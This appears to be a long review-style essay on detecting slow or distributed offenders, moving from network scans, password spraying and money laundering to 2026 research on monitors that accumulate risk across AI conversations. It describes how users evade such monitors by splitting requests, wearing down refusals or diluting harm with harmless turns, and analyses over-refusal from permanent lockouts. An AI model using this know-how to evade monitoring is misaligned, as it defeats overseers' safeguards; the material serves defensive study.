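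IRS managers, a federal prosecutor and a judge all had to approve a warrant. But if they all see the same list of deposits, the third approval adds little to the first. A review makes a flag more reliable only if the reviewer looks at something the detector did not, such as the owner's insurance policy or the books of the business.

Reviewing first gives a guilty person more time, as the IRS feared, particularly if the reviewer has to question that person. An investigator can reduce this risk by starting with records the suspect does not control, and can still act immediately on separate evidence of a serious crime. Most of the cases the auditors examined had no such evidence. A tax audit would have been a better response to someone who seemed to be hiding income, and it could have found evasion that a quick settlement left undiscovered.

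Penalties that people can't afford to challenge also make a detector's errors harder to measure. Almost every owner settled or gave up, so the IRS could have mistaken a lack of court defeats for accuracy. Only an outside audit, years later, showed how rarely the seizures had reached criminal enterprises. Anyone who runs such a detector, including an AI company that suspends accounts, could measure its errors much sooner by fully investigating a random sample of flagged cases before imposing a penalty.

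## One actor behind many addresses or many depositors

A detector that keeps a separate record for each address or account can catch slower offenders by keeping those records longer. That doesn't help against someone who changes address after every act, because each record holds only one act however long the detector keeps it. In the earlier example of a monitor that checks each user three times, three flags on one user were strong evidence, but one flag on each of three users would be almost no evidence, even if the same person controlled all three accounts.

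An attacker can therefore split acts among more identities instead of spreading them over more time, which is why Kang and colleagues considered a scan's duration and its number of addresses together. A longer memory helps a monitor less when new identities are easier to get, and someone who controls thousands of infected computers can use another internet address with almost no effort.

### Scans and password guessing from many addresses

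Password guessers had a reason to spread their attempts across many addresses once administrators installed programs that block an address after several failed logins. *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, 2008) describes a computer that received 216 login attempts in 32 hours from at least 138 addresses. The guessers apparently spread the attempts out to avoid triggering such programs. But the attempts from different addresses moved through one alphabetical series of usernames almost in step, which the computer's owner could see by reading them all together.

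A far larger scan followed in 2011, when Sality, a botnet (a network of infected computers under common control), searched for servers that handle internet phone calls. Dainotti, King and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of a “/0” Stealth Scan from a Botnet*, concluded that the scan covered all of IPv4, the internet's older system of about 4.3 billion addresses. They monitored a block of unused addresses that makes up 1/256 of that space. In 12 days the block received about 20 million probes from almost 3 million source addresses, more than a million of which sent only one. If the botnet probed the rest of the address space at the same rate, it sent a total of roughly 5 billion probes.

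The scan would have been hard to detect from an ordinary network. A network with 256 addresses received about 309 probes over the whole scan, and only about 34 a day in the busiest phase, most likely each from a different source. Keeping good records for each source on a larger network would have helped little. The average source probed about seven addresses in the researchers' block of 16.8 million, so it would have had roughly a one-in-twenty chance of sending even one probe to a network the size of the Berkeley laboratory's. Threshold Random Walk needs at least four failures from a source before flagging it, so it would have caught only the busiest sources, one of which probed 17,613 addresses in the block.

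Egypt's internet shutdown helped show that a single controller was behind the scan. The country cut itself off from most of the internet in late January 2011, and Dainotti and colleagues saw no probes from Egyptian addresses until it reconnected. If the botnet had been forging its source addresses, some forged Egyptian ones would probably have appeared. A worm on other Egyptian computers could still send packets out of the country during the shutdown, so the scanning computers probably sent no probes because they could not receive instructions. The number of addresses overstates the number of computers, since many home connections change address from time to time.

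The intruders who read Microsoft's corporate email in the winter of 2023–24 worked slowly and from many addresses. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) identifies them as a group that the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. They used password spraying, which is trying a few likely passwords on several accounts instead of many passwords on one. They made few attempts on few accounts, and sent them through residential proxies, which pass traffic through addresses that ordinary households also use. Eventually they got into an old test account that had no second login step, and from there they reached staff mailboxes.

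Microsoft considered it infeasible to detect such a group from lists of known bad addresses because the addresses changed too quickly. Its investigators found the intrusion on January 12, 2024, in the logs of a service that programs use to read mailboxes. Changing addresses can itself leave evidence if the defender keeps records by account, because an account's real owner seldom signs in from many unfamiliar places. For this reason, Microsoft expects residential proxies to set off more of its account alerts.

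In October 2024 Microsoft described password spraying through thousands of hacked home and small-office addresses, with very few password guesses on each account. The total for any one address or account would then look normal, although the total for the whole organisation might look unusual.

Shutting off the source of an attack can achieve little, as a recent campaign shows. *No (Bad) CAP* (2026), by the security company Huntress, reports more than 81 million login attempts on the company's customers between June 12 and June 26, 2026. The attackers got into at least 78 accounts at 64 organisations, or about one account per million attempts, apparently with passwords that had leaked in earlier breaches and never been changed. Huntress complained to the hosting provider, which suspended the customer responsible, and the attacks from those addresses stopped. The attacks soon resumed from a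 second provider, and 87% of the accounts tried from there had already been targets in June. By mid-July, about 1.5 million attempts a day were coming from a third provider.

Huntress recommends looking first for attempts in which the password was correct, rather than using the number of attempts to decide which customers to help first, because the most heavily attacked organisations were the least often compromised. Many victims had a second login step, but their settings did not apply it to the route the attackers used. Closing that gap would have stopped the attempts from every provider.

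### Watching the target

If the source of an attack keeps changing, defenders can track its targets instead. In *Re: slow scans?*, a message to an intrusion detection mailing list, Gula (2003) observed that attackers had the advantage because they could easily vary their address and the time between packets. He suggested counting failed connections across the whole network over several days and watching ports on which the network offers no service.

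*Exposure Maps* (Whyte, van Oorschot and Kranakis, 2006) turned the second idea into a complete method. During a training period, software lists every combination of internal computer and port that answers a request from outside. The administrator checks this list, the exposure map, against the network's security policy in case it includes a hidden service set up by an intruder. After that, the software records every attempt to reach a combination that is not on the map. Because a single packet is enough to be recorded and the software has to keep only the map in memory, scanners gain nothing by waiting or changing address.

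The researchers tested the method for two weeks at a university laboratory with 62 computers. An outsider could have tried about 8 million combinations of machine and port, but the map contained only 11 of them. The software recorded 776,074 attempts outside the map. The researchers sorted these attempts afterwards and found six computers from one block of addresses that had probed the same eight ports on every machine throughout the two weeks. They also found a slow scan from a single address.

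Those 776,074 records come to about 55,000 a day for a very small network. Nearly all may be genuine scans, but no administrator could investigate so many, and most are probably not worth investigating. The method makes scans easy to detect, but the defender still has to decide which ones matter. To decide this, Whyte and colleagues went back to grouping the attempts by source, which works less well the more often a scanner changes address.

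The map also misses anyone who probes only the services the network offers, as an attacker who already has a list of its servers could do. Whyte and colleagues considered such precise probing unlikely, because a scanner looking for web servers would normally try machines that don't have one, and they classed it as an attack, not a scan. The trial was too small to show how stable a map would be on a network where laptops come and go.

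The block of unused addresses that recorded the 2011 botnet scan works like an exposure map with no entries. Login servers need a different approach, because honest users contact them all day and often mistype their passwords.

### Finding the attack before the attackers

*Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing* (Javed and Paxson, 2013) describes a detector for this case, tested on records from the Berkeley laboratory covering 2005 to 2012. SSH is a widely used way to log in to remote computers, and the laboratory had 2,243 SSH servers and 4,364 users. The detector first checks whether the laboratory as a whole is under attack, and only then looks for the computers responsible.

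The detector first divides the laboratory's login attempts into blocks with the same number of attempts and counts the failures in each, regardless of who made them. Blocks of equal duration would be harder to compare because they could contain different numbers of attempts, and a 50% failure rate could easily be chance in four attempts but would be striking in 50. The counts feed a cumulative sum, so a small but lasting rise in failures eventually raises an alarm.

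The researchers needed a model of honest mistakes to predict how often they would do the same. Honest failures varied more from block to block than they would have if every login had the same independent chance of failing, because some users are more careless than others and someone who has forgotten a password fails several times in a row. The researchers therefore used a beta-binomial distribution, which allows for the extra variation. With it, they expected about 16 false alarms in eight years, and they got 12 after removing the apparent attackers from the records.

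About three-quarters of the alarms in the full records disappeared when the researchers removed the busiest source, so they set those aside as the work of one computer. For the remaining alarms, they separated the attackers from honest users logging in at the same time. They first cleared any combination of remote computer and username that had logged in successfully before, since its user did not need to guess the password. This cleared about 100 combinations on an average day with an attack. They also cleared people who had apparently mistyped their own username.

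The researchers searched the remaining alarms by hand for "coordination glue", their term for signs that several computers were working on the same task. Usually these computers were trying the same set of servers or the same username. Searching by hand was practical because so few alarms remained.

The detector flagged 99 periods of distributed attack, and nine were false alarms. In 62 of the 90 real attack periods, the attacking computers shared a set of target servers, and in 25 they shared the username "root", the administrator's account. The researchers identified 9,306 attacking computers and wrongly included 37 harmless ones, or about 0.4%. They grouped the attacks into 35 campaigns, two of which broke in. As far as they could tell, the laboratory had never noticed one of those two.

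These results are impressive, but the number of attacks the detector missed is unknown because nobody had an independent list of them. Much of the improvement came from combining the servers' records. Separate detectors on each server would have missed all the campaigns, while one that added up each source's attempts across the laboratory could have caught many. In at least three campaigns, each source made too few attempts to be caught that way, and the attacks showed up only in the site-wide count.

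Once a defender knows from an alarm that an attack is under way, weak evidence against a particular source becomes more useful, because attackers are much more common than usual. Three failed logins followed by a success normally come from an honest user who mistyped a password. During an attack, the same sequence from a computer that has never logged in before may be the only sign that a guess has worked.

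A site-wide count limits the attacker's total effort, and using more addresses doesn't raise that limit. But the limit is loose on a busy site. Berkeley had around 500 password logins a day. By the square-root law described earlier, an attacker could hide at least ten times as many guesses within the ordinary variation of a service with a hundred times as many logins. The service can lower the limit by excluding familiar users from the count, or by keeping separate counts for different groups of servers, although each additional count is another source of false alarms.

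### Linking addresses to one actor

Defenders cannot tell from a site-wide alarm whom to block. They can try to link the sources by their targets, as Javed and Paxson did, or by other clues. *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts*, by Ghiëtte, Griffioen and Doerr, proposes identifying the software behind each login attempt, because an attacker who uses many computers will probably run the same software on all of them to save effort. An attacker would have to maintain several different tools to avoid being linked this way.

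Scanners who cooperate should cover many addresses between them with little overlap, so an earlier algorithm by Carrie Gates searches for a group of sources whose targets fit this pattern. Javed and Paxson point out that it can only group sources that another detector has already flagged, so it misses the quietest attacks.

Links of this kind can be wrong because attackers often share or buy the same lists of usernames and leaked passwords, so two unrelated groups may try the same accounts. The 87% overlap in the 2026 campaign is good evidence that the attackers had moved to a new provider, mainly because the overlap appeared soon after the first provider cut them off. Without that timing, a shared list would be a plausible explanation. Source addresses can also mislead defenders. Whyte and colleagues describe a scan that an attacker bounces off an uninvolved computer, which most detectors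 then identify as the scanner.

Comparing records with other sites can settle some of these doubts. Javed and Paxson looked for the Berkeley attackers in records from four other places and found 16 of the 35 campaigns in at least one of them. On average, about 70% of the attacking computers in those campaigns had appeared elsewhere during the same period. But one of the quietest campaigns appeared nowhere else, so pooled records would not have exposed it. Its computers all tried the same six usernames, all valid at the laboratory, so the attackers had evidently chosen their target and knew something about it.

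### Linking depositors

Banks have an advantage because they know their customers' names. Under rules that followed the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, a US bank must obtain a name, date of birth, address and identification number from anyone who opens an account, and take reasonable steps to verify them. The bank can therefore add up a customer's cash deposits across accounts at several branches. Someone who wants a second identity needs forged papers, a company to hide behind or another person.

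Smurfing networks move money through other people. The couriers who bought cashier's checks at more than 500 bank branches around Los Angeles in the 1980s were an early example. Today's networks also use money mules, who receive money in their own accounts and pass it on for someone else, sometimes without realising that this is criminal. A mule's identification is genuine, so the bank can't find out whom the mule is working for by checking it more carefully.

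A bank can still find some of these networks from its own records, for example when several new customers give the same telephone number or send their money on to the same account. But if the mules use different banks, each bank may see just one customer with a few modest deposits.

Section 314(b) of the same Act lets US financial institutions voluntarily tell one another about customers they suspect of money laundering or terrorist financing. An institution has to register with FinCEN, check that the other party has too, keep what it learns confidential and use it only for permitted purposes, such as deciding whether to file a SAR. In return, the law protects it from liability to the customer for sharing the information, a risk that had discouraged banks from volunteering such details in the 1980s.

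Banks can use section 314(b) to follow money from one institution to the next. But a bank usually asks other banks about someone it already suspects, so the arrangement has much the same weakness as Gates's algorithm. If ten banks each have one mule whose deposits look ordinary, none of them has a reason to ask.

### Project Aurora

Finding a network like that requires analysing the banks' records together. In *Project Aurora* (2023), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, tested how much this would help. Real payment records from many banks and countries are very hard to obtain, so the team created artificial ones. They covered two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses, who used 29 financial institutions in six countries. A statistical model based on real domestic payments determined who paid whom, how often and how much, and the team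 compared the artificial data with real-world data and official statistics.

The team then added two kinds of laundering schemes. In the smurfing schemes, cash entered one or more accounts in amounts below the reporting threshold, then usually passed through further accounts and was recombined at the end. The amount shrank slightly at each step because the people involved kept a share. The other schemes moved money through several layers of accounts in different institutions and countries, with the number of accounts per layer first growing and then shrinking.

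The project compared three views of the same payments. In the first, each institution saw only its own payments. In the second, an analyst saw all the payments in one country, and in the third, those of all six countries. The team tested several machine-learning models against a set of fixed rules like those many banks use today. One of the models was a graph neural network, which learns from both the accounts and the pattern of connections between them.

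Pooling worked best when the analyst had data from all six countries and analysed the payments as a network. According to BIS's *Project Aurora* web page, updated in July 2025, the new methods found up to three times as many complex schemes as today's approach, in which banks work separately and use fixed rules, and cut false positives by up to 80%. The trade publication Fintech Nexus reports detection rates of 60% to 75% with pooled data, compared with an average of less than 25% for current approaches.

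BIS cites estimates that 90% to 95% of banks' laundering alerts are false. Suppose a bank has 100 alerts, of which five are true. If it could triple the true alerts and cut the false ones by 80%, it would have 15 true alerts and 19 false ones, so 44% would be true instead of 5%. But the tripling and the 80% cut are the best results the project achieved, and nobody has shown that banks could achieve both at once in practice.

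The headline figures also do not show how much of the gain came from pooling alone, because the benchmark used fixed rules on separate data, while the best results came from machine learning on pooled data.

The artificial data probably also made the task easier. Every record was complete and in the same format, unlike records at real banks. The team knew which payments were criminal, so it could train some of the models on correct labels, and the simulated launderers didn't change their methods in response to the detector. No scheme lasted longer than 14 days, so the project tested the detection of money split among identities, but we can learn little from it about launderers who also move money slowly.

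The project tested ways to pool the data without exposing customers. One was encryption that lets a computer analyse records without decrypting them. Another was federated learning, in which each institution trains a shared model on its own records and passes on only the resulting model updates. BIS suggests that countries could pool their data at home and use federated learning across borders, which would avoid sending records abroad but might catch fewer schemes.

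BIS's *Project Hertha* used simulated transactions to test what the operator of a payment system could detect. The operator handles payments for many banks, so it already has the records in one place. The project measured how much the operator's wider view added to what simulated banks could detect when each monitored accounts alone, which is closer to the question that Aurora's headline figures leave open. In July 2025 BIS began a second phase of Aurora, intended to include real-world trials, and invited case studies of privacy technology in use.

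### Shared targets, reliable identities and permission to pool data

Watching the target works only if the offender's acts converge somewhere that one defender can see. The Berkeley laboratory could count failed logins across all its servers because it ran them. The probes in the 2011 botnet scan did not converge anywhere in particular, so it took an enormous block of unused addresses to reveal the scan. Launderers have to bring their money together again before the organiser can spend it, but they can do that in an account at another bank or in another country.

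To link identities, a defender needs something about the offender that is hard to change. An internet address is usually easy to change. A bank customer's legal identity is somewhat harder, but a launderer can recruit more mules. The offender's methods, such as the software they use or where the money ends up, may be harder to change than a name or address.

Either method may require records from several organisations, and some records are much easier to share than others. Dainotti and colleagues checked their findings against a public collection of attack reports and traffic samples from a link across the Pacific. The samples contained no message content or real addresses, so they revealed little about the people using the link. Bank records, by contrast, show where people shop, what they earn and whom they support. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority notes in its *Research Note* that legal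 and privacy constraints often restrict the sharing of such data. It too created an artificial dataset, based on real accounts, for researchers to use instead. Conversations with an AI model can be at least as private as bank records, which limits what AI companies could share to connect one person's accounts at different providers.

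## Monitors that add up risk within one conversation

An AI company that adds up evidence within a single conversation doesn't have to link identities, because all the turns come from one account. It also already has the text. It still has to decide how much weight to give earlier turns as new ones arrive, and several research groups published answers in 2026.

### What a check of each turn misses

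Suppose someone asks a model where a named person works, which gyms are near that office, when the person's running club meets and what car appears in their public photographs. People ask each of these questions for ordinary reasons, but together the answers would help a stalker. A monitor that scores each turn and then discards the score does not measure this combined risk.

Mishra and colleagues call this conversational risk accumulation and define it with two scores. One, g, depends only on the current turn. The other, G, also depends on everything before it. A harmful conversation shows accumulated risk when

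highest g < τ, but highest G ≥ θ

where τ and θ are the thresholds for single turns and for the conversation. Their tests began with three kinds of case. A user can break a forbidden request into fragments, gradually wear down the model's refusals, or collect facts that are sensitive only in combination.

How much a single-turn check misses depends on the attack. In *THRD*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) took two defences designed for single requests and applied them to every turn of a conversation. Against one automated attack, which tries many branching conversations, the defences cut the success rate from 73–90% to less than 7%. Against another, in which several AI agents plan an escalating conversation together, 17–86% of attempts still succeeded. The target models were small ones from 2024, so the figures are more useful for comparing defences than for judging the risk to current models.

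### Three signals and a six-turn window

The framework that Mishra and colleagues published in July 2026 calculates three signals after every turn.

The first is drift, or how far the conversation has moved from the user's opening purpose. Software converts that purpose and a summary of the current conversation into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Drift is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, so it is zero while the subject stays the same and rises as the subject changes.

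The second measures disclosure by listing the facts the model has revealed about each person, organisation or place. A public fact adds 0.05 to that subject's total and a restricted one adds 0.35. The software then multiplies each total by the square of the share of the profile that is complete, so a half-complete profile counts at a quarter of its weight. The last few facts revealed therefore count for much more than the first few.

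The third signal is the trend in refusals over a window of six turns, which rises when the model refuses less and less. A wider window is less sensitive to chance but slower, because the signal needs a full window of turns after refusals start to decline.

After rescaling, the simplest version combines them as

risk = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × disclosure + 0.20 × decline in refusals

Older turns affect the three signals differently. Drift measures how far the conversation has moved from its opening, so it falls if the conversation returns to its first subject. The refusal signal excludes anything older than its window. The disclosure record keeps every fact, but that takes a lot of resources in long conversations, so the paper suggests an optional decay that gives old facts less weight over time.

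The paper also treats forgetting as a weakness. It says an adversary could add risk no faster than the window's decay removes it, or mix in harmless turns. It also says a short memory can miss a subject that comes up early and returns much later. As one remedy, it proposes clearing a conversation only after a sustained period of low risk and counting repeated near-alarms as a warning sign. This is similar to how the slow-scan detector kept a list of suspicious sources from one window to the next.

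### How the scores performed

To test the framework, the researchers generated 1,200 conversations of eight user turns each. Half were harmful, and each harmful one had a harmless counterpart on a similar topic. They made a second set by having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, reword the template sentences. The table gives the AUROC on each set. The figures in brackets are the share of harmless conversations flagged at a threshold meant to catch 90% of harmful ones.

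| Method | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Simple weighted score | 0.598 (67%) | 0.569 (73%) |
| Learned score | 0.993 (1%) | 0.829 (43%) |
| Learned score trained to ignore the type of attack | 0.919 (29%) | 0.919 (18%) |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the whole transcript | 1.000 (0%) | 1.000 (0%) |

The simple score did hardly better than chance overall, but its results varied greatly by type of attack. It ranked conversations almost perfectly when the user split up a request or wore down refusals. When the user collected facts about a person, its AUROC was 0.159, so it usually scored the harmless conversation higher. The harmful conversations concerned invented people, while the harmless ones concerned historical figures such as Marie Curie, whose names the software recognised more often. It therefore recorded more disclosures in the harmless conversations. Changing the memory length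 would not have corrected this, because the disclosure counts themselves were misleading.

The learned score comes from a small neural network that processes the signals turn by turn, along with details such as the length of each answer. The score's drop from 0.993 to 0.829 suggests that the network had partly memorised the wording of the templates. The researchers then trained another version to keep the type of attack out of its internal summary. That version did worse on the original wording but no worse on the reworded set.

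Neither version worked well on attack types missing from its training data. When the researchers trained the first version on two types and tested it on the third, its AUROC was 1.000 for worn-down refusals, 0.447 for split requests and 0.000 for collected facts. In the last case, it ranked every harmful conversation below every harmless one. When the researchers added two more types to the test set and trained on four of the five at a time, the average AUROC for the unseen type rose to about 0.63. This is a serious limitation because an AI company can't expect to have examples of every future method.

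The learned scores did better than this suggests on attacks written by people. On 750 such attacks and 222 ordinary conversations, all three user turns long, they reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93 without training on human examples. But although the first learned version ranked these conversations well, it caught only 21% of the attacks because its alarm threshold, chosen on the artificial data, was too high.

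Small changes to that threshold can have large effects. In one test of the version that ignores the type of attack, raising the threshold by less than 0.02 cut the share of ordinary conversations it flagged from 100% to zero, and it still caught every attack in the benchmark. The researchers recommend the higher threshold, but they chose it using the same 1,000 ordinary conversations on which they report no false alarms. The highest-scoring of those conversations was only just below the threshold, so a different sample could easily produce some false alarms.

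Mishra and colleagues also describe three tests of how an adaptive user might lower the signals, including one that adds harmless turns between the harmful ones. They explain how they would measure the effect and cite these tests as support for their main claims, but report no results from them.

The nearest evidence comes from one of the two added conversation types, in which a harmful request sits among long harmless turns. The simple score had an AUROC of 0.255 on these conversations. The learned score had an AUROC of 0.974 when its training included this type and 0.636 when it did not. Because the harm is in a single request, these conversations test whether harmless material can hide one bad turn, but not whether it can hide many slightly suspicious ones.

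### Reading the whole transcript

A monitor can have a language model read the entire conversation and judge whether it is harmful, instead of adding up scores. The model sees every turn unless the conversation is too long for it to read at once.

GPT-4o-mini made no mistakes on the benchmark. Two small open models built for moderation, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, scored at least 0.99 on the larger reworded set. The results suggest that any model that read all eight turns could easily detect the harm, and that the simple score lost most of that evidence when it reduced the conversation to three numbers.

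Llama Guard 3's AUROC fell to 0.695 on the human-written attacks, while Qwen3Guard's stayed at 0.997. The paper also reports that Qwen3Guard flagged all the harmless conversations when set to detect 90% of attacks. That is impossible for a detector with an AUROC of 0.997, so one of the two figures must be wrong.

Mishra and colleagues argue that reading transcripts with GPT-4o-mini is too slow, expensive and intrusive for routine use. The argument about expense looks weak, because they put the price at about $0.0003 per conversation, or $300 for a million. Llama Guard 3 took 84 milliseconds to read an eight-turn transcript, while their three signals took 73 milliseconds per turn at that length. The privacy objection applies mainly when a company sends transcripts to another firm, because the model's provider already has the transcripts.

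To catch harm before a conversation ends, the monitor has to reread the transcript after every turn, which takes much more computation in long conversations. Over eight turns it reads 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 turns in total, and over 128 turns it reads 8,256. A running score could need much less computation because it uses only the old total and the new turn. Another option is to condense the transcript before a moderation model reads it. *Peak + Accumulation* cites a method that does this, which cut the amount of text processed by about 95% and still caught 94% of attacks.

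### Why an average can't exceed its largest score

Some monitors can't call a language model because they have to work almost instantly. Many companies put a filter of this kind between their applications and an AI model to decide whether to let each request through. *Peak + Accumulation*, from March 2026, proposes a formula for such filters. The filter compares each message with lists of suspicious phrases, and each category with a match adds a fixed amount to that turn's score.

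A designer might first think of averaging these scores, perhaps giving recent turns more weight:

average = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The average can never exceed the largest turn score, M, whatever the weights and however long the conversation. Replacing every s with M can only raise the top line, and the result is then M × (w₁ + … + wₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ), which is M. If the threshold is higher than every turn's score, persistence alone will never cause an alarm.

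In the paper's example, four turns each score 0.5 and the threshold is 0.7. The average is 0.5, the same as after one such turn, so the filter lets the conversation continue. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would catch it, but would also flag a conversation that consisted of one such message.

The proposed formula starts from the highest turn score and adds to it:

score = peak + 0.45 × share of turns with a match + 0.15 × (number of categories − 1)

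The filter adds one bonus if scores keep rising and another if the user keeps sending nearly the same message, and it caps the total at 1. In the example, the peak is 0.5, every turn has a match and there is only one category, so the score is 0.5 + 0.45 + 0 = 0.95 and the filter blocks the request.

The formula flagged 90.8% of 588 attacks and 1.20% of 10,066 harmless conversations. About 82% of the conversations it flagged were attacks, but attacks made up more than 5% of the test set. If only one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations would be attacks at the same error rates.

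The attacks were also fairly artificial. Nearly all consisted of suspicious sentences taken from single prompts, sorted into the filter's own categories and assembled into conversations. Raising the weight on persistence from 0.375 to 0.4 increased the detection rate from 77% to 90%, because a large group of similarly built attacks crossed the threshold together. Real attacks would probably vary more, so such a change would have a smaller, less predictable effect.

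Neither the filter nor the averaging formula caught any of the attacks in two other collections, which used gradual escalation or social pressure in innocuous language. If no message contains a suspicious phrase, every turn scores zero and there is nothing to add up. The paper excludes these collections from its main results because phrase matching can't detect such attacks, but they are the kind of gradual harm that a check of single turns is most likely to miss.

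In this design the peak never falls, so a user can't erase the effect of one very suspicious turn. But harmless turns lower the share of turns with a match. Of the 54 attacks the filter missed, 15 began with harmless turns that lowered this share.

### A cumulative sum over turns

Yan and colleagues take their evidence from inside the model. Their detector, published in April 2026, reads the model's internal activity at each turn and estimates the probability r that the model is giving in to a harmful request. It converts r into log-odds and feeds the result into a cumulative sum:

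total = max(0, previous total + log(r / (1 − r)) − baseline)

The baseline is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. If a typical harmless turn has r = 0.1, for example, the baseline is about −2.2. A turn with r = 0.2 has log-odds of about −1.4, so it adds 0.8 to the total, even though the detector scores that turn as probably harmless. Five such turns add about 4. Turns below the baseline reduce the total, and time has no effect on it.

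When the total is fairly high but still below the alarm level, the detector simulates the model's internal state over the next three turns. It runs eight simulations with the kinds of message that attackers send and eight with harmless ones. If the simulated attacks end with much higher totals than the harmless simulations, the detector raises the alarm early.

On three sets of test conversations, the detector reached an AUROC between 0.908 and 0.915, with false-positive rates of 6.6% to 8.0%. On average, it raised an alarm 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model's first harmful answer. Each of five moderation models that judged every turn separately raised its alarm after that answer, on average.

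The researchers also removed parts of the detector to see what each contributed. Without the cumulative sum, it caught more attacks (93.8% instead of 88.7%) and warned earlier, but its false-positive rate rose from 7.9% to 13.8%. Sequential detection theory predicts this trade-off, since waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms.

Shuffling the order of the turns lowered the AUROC from 0.908 to 0.633. A network that processed each turn separately scored 0.517, little better than chance. Most of the useful evidence in these conversations was therefore in the order of the turns.

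Results are likely to be weaker in practice. GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations, and the researchers replaced any in which a safety classifier flagged a turn. Real users ask plenty of innocent questions that look alarming, so the false-positive rate would probably be higher than 8%. Even at 8%, the monitor would raise 80,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations.

The early warning also depends on the researchers' choice to count an answer as harmful only when at least two of three classifiers flagged it. If one flag is enough, the alarm comes about one and a half turns too late on average. The detector has to read the model's internal activity, so only someone who runs the model can use it. The researchers tested it on one small model, and most of the conversations were short, averaging about five turns in the largest collection. We don't know how the total would behave over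 hundreds of turns.

### A refusal that never expires

The defence that Ma and colleagues published in June 2026 uses language models at three points. One rates the current request from 1 to 5. Another reads the conversation so far and decides whether it is heading towards harm, and a third checks whether the model's last answer could help someone cause harm. The defence combines them as

score = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × H

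R is the rating of the current request, and H combines the other two verdicts from the previous turn. The history counts in full when the current request looks harmless (R = 1) and not at all when it has the highest rating (R = 5). The score gets a further penalty if it has not fallen over the last three turns.

A low score leads to a normal answer, a medium score to a cautious one and a high score to a refusal. After one such refusal, the defence refuses everything else in the conversation without evaluating it, so waiting or sending harmless messages cannot reverse the decision.

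In the main tests, attacks succeeded between 0.2% and 4.0% of the time, compared with between 73% and 100% without a defence. The permanent refusal accounted for only a small part of this improvement. In one set of tests, removing it raised the success rate from 1.59% to 5.15%, while removing the model that reads the history raised it to 26.07%. The defence takes 15 to 22 seconds per turn on a single graphics card, mostly because the model has to read the history.

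Ma and colleagues did not measure how often the permanent refusal locks out honest users. They tested false refusals with single questions that sound dangerous but are not, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and a permanent refusal can't affect a test that ends after one question. The defence refused 12.4% of these questions with one model, up from 9.6% without it, and 18.8% with the other, up from 16.0%.

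A simple calculation shows why the cost could be large. Suppose an honest user has a 1% chance of a mistaken refusal on each turn, independently of the others. With ordinary refusals, the user loses one turn in a hundred. With permanent ones, the chance of being locked out at some point in a 20-turn conversation is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

and the user loses about one turn in ten on average. A toxicologist, whose ordinary questions look alarming more often, would lose more.

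The researchers chose the permanent refusal for systems where security matters most, and accept that it may be "overly conservative" for general use. They suggest letting a conversation recover when the evidence is uncertain. Mishra and colleagues recommend milder steps. The system first asks the user to explain the purpose, then adds checks or switches to a more cautious model, and ends the conversation only if the risk persists. This would give an honest user a chance to explain before losing access.

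### Designs that use decay

Decay over time is not central to the score in any of the four designs, but some monitors for AI agents rely on giving older evidence less weight or discarding it. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, such as approving a payment, so a monitor has to watch its actions as well as the conversation.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FinHarness*, designed one for financial agents. After each message from the user, it updates a risk score:

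new score = max(risk of this message, γ × old score)

γ is normally 0.7, so an isolated weak signal soon fades. But if the user has ever claimed to be in a test mode, invented an approval code or referred to something that doesn't exist, γ becomes 1 and the score no longer falls. Strong evidence therefore lasts longer than weak evidence, much as Spice kept unusual packets for longer.

This score can't exceed its largest input either, because the formula takes the larger of two numbers instead of adding them. A separate total adds up the weak signals from the agent's last five steps. When that total is high, a stronger language model checks the next step.

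In a test with 107 attacks and 107 legitimate cases, the monitor reduced the share of successful attacks from 38.3% to 15.0%, while approvals of legitimate cases fell only from 41.1% to 39.3%. Jia and colleagues say users can't "cool down" the score after one of the three strong signals, which follows from the formula. This protection doesn't help against someone who gives only weak signals. The researchers did not test the monitor without its decay, and they warn that their results don't show how it would perform against an attacker who knew its settings.

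*DreamGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps two averages of an agent's risk. One is a moving average in which old steps gradually lose weight, and the other covers only the most recent steps. The first detects weak evidence that persists, and the second shows short rises that the first would smooth out. Both lose old evidence as the agent takes more steps.

*ClawSentry* (2026) uses clock time instead. It counts an agent's high-risk actions and drops those older than a limit set by the operator. It also looks for bursts of activity, and gives certain dangerous commands the highest rating whatever the agent did before. Clock time may suit agents better than it suits conversations, because an agent can take dozens of steps in a minute, so a memory of a few steps would cover just seconds.

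### What has been tested about time

The table compares what each design forgets within one conversation or task.

| Design | What lowers the score | What stays | Does time alone lower it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues, simple score | A return to the opening subject, or a drop in refusals leaving the window | Disclosed facts | Only with the optional decay |
| *Peak + Accumulation* | Harmless turns | The highest turn score and the categories matched | No |
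| Yan and colleagues | Turns below the baseline | Nothing permanently | No |
| Ma and colleagues | A less alarming request or history, before any refusal | The refusal | No |
| Jia and colleagues | Further messages after a weak signal | Strong signals | No |
| *DreamGuard* | Later low-risk steps | Nothing permanently | No |
| *ClawSentry* | Old actions passing the time limit | Nothing beyond the limit | Yes |

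Most of these scores would be the same whether eight turns took five minutes or five weeks, so within one conversation they are vulnerable to dilution but not to pacing. Tests of the four main designs likewise treat a conversation as a series of turns and never vary the time between them. Nobody has measured how the optional time decay in the framework by Mishra and colleagues affects detection.

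A detector for computer security logs does use decay by the clock. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the activity of a large company's staff and machines, with attacks hidden among ordinary events. One of the detectors keeps a risk r for each person or device and updates it with each new signal of weight w:

r = 1 − (1 − old r) × (1 − w)

Two signals of weight 0.5 therefore give a risk of 0.75. Between signals the risk decays, halving every six hours.

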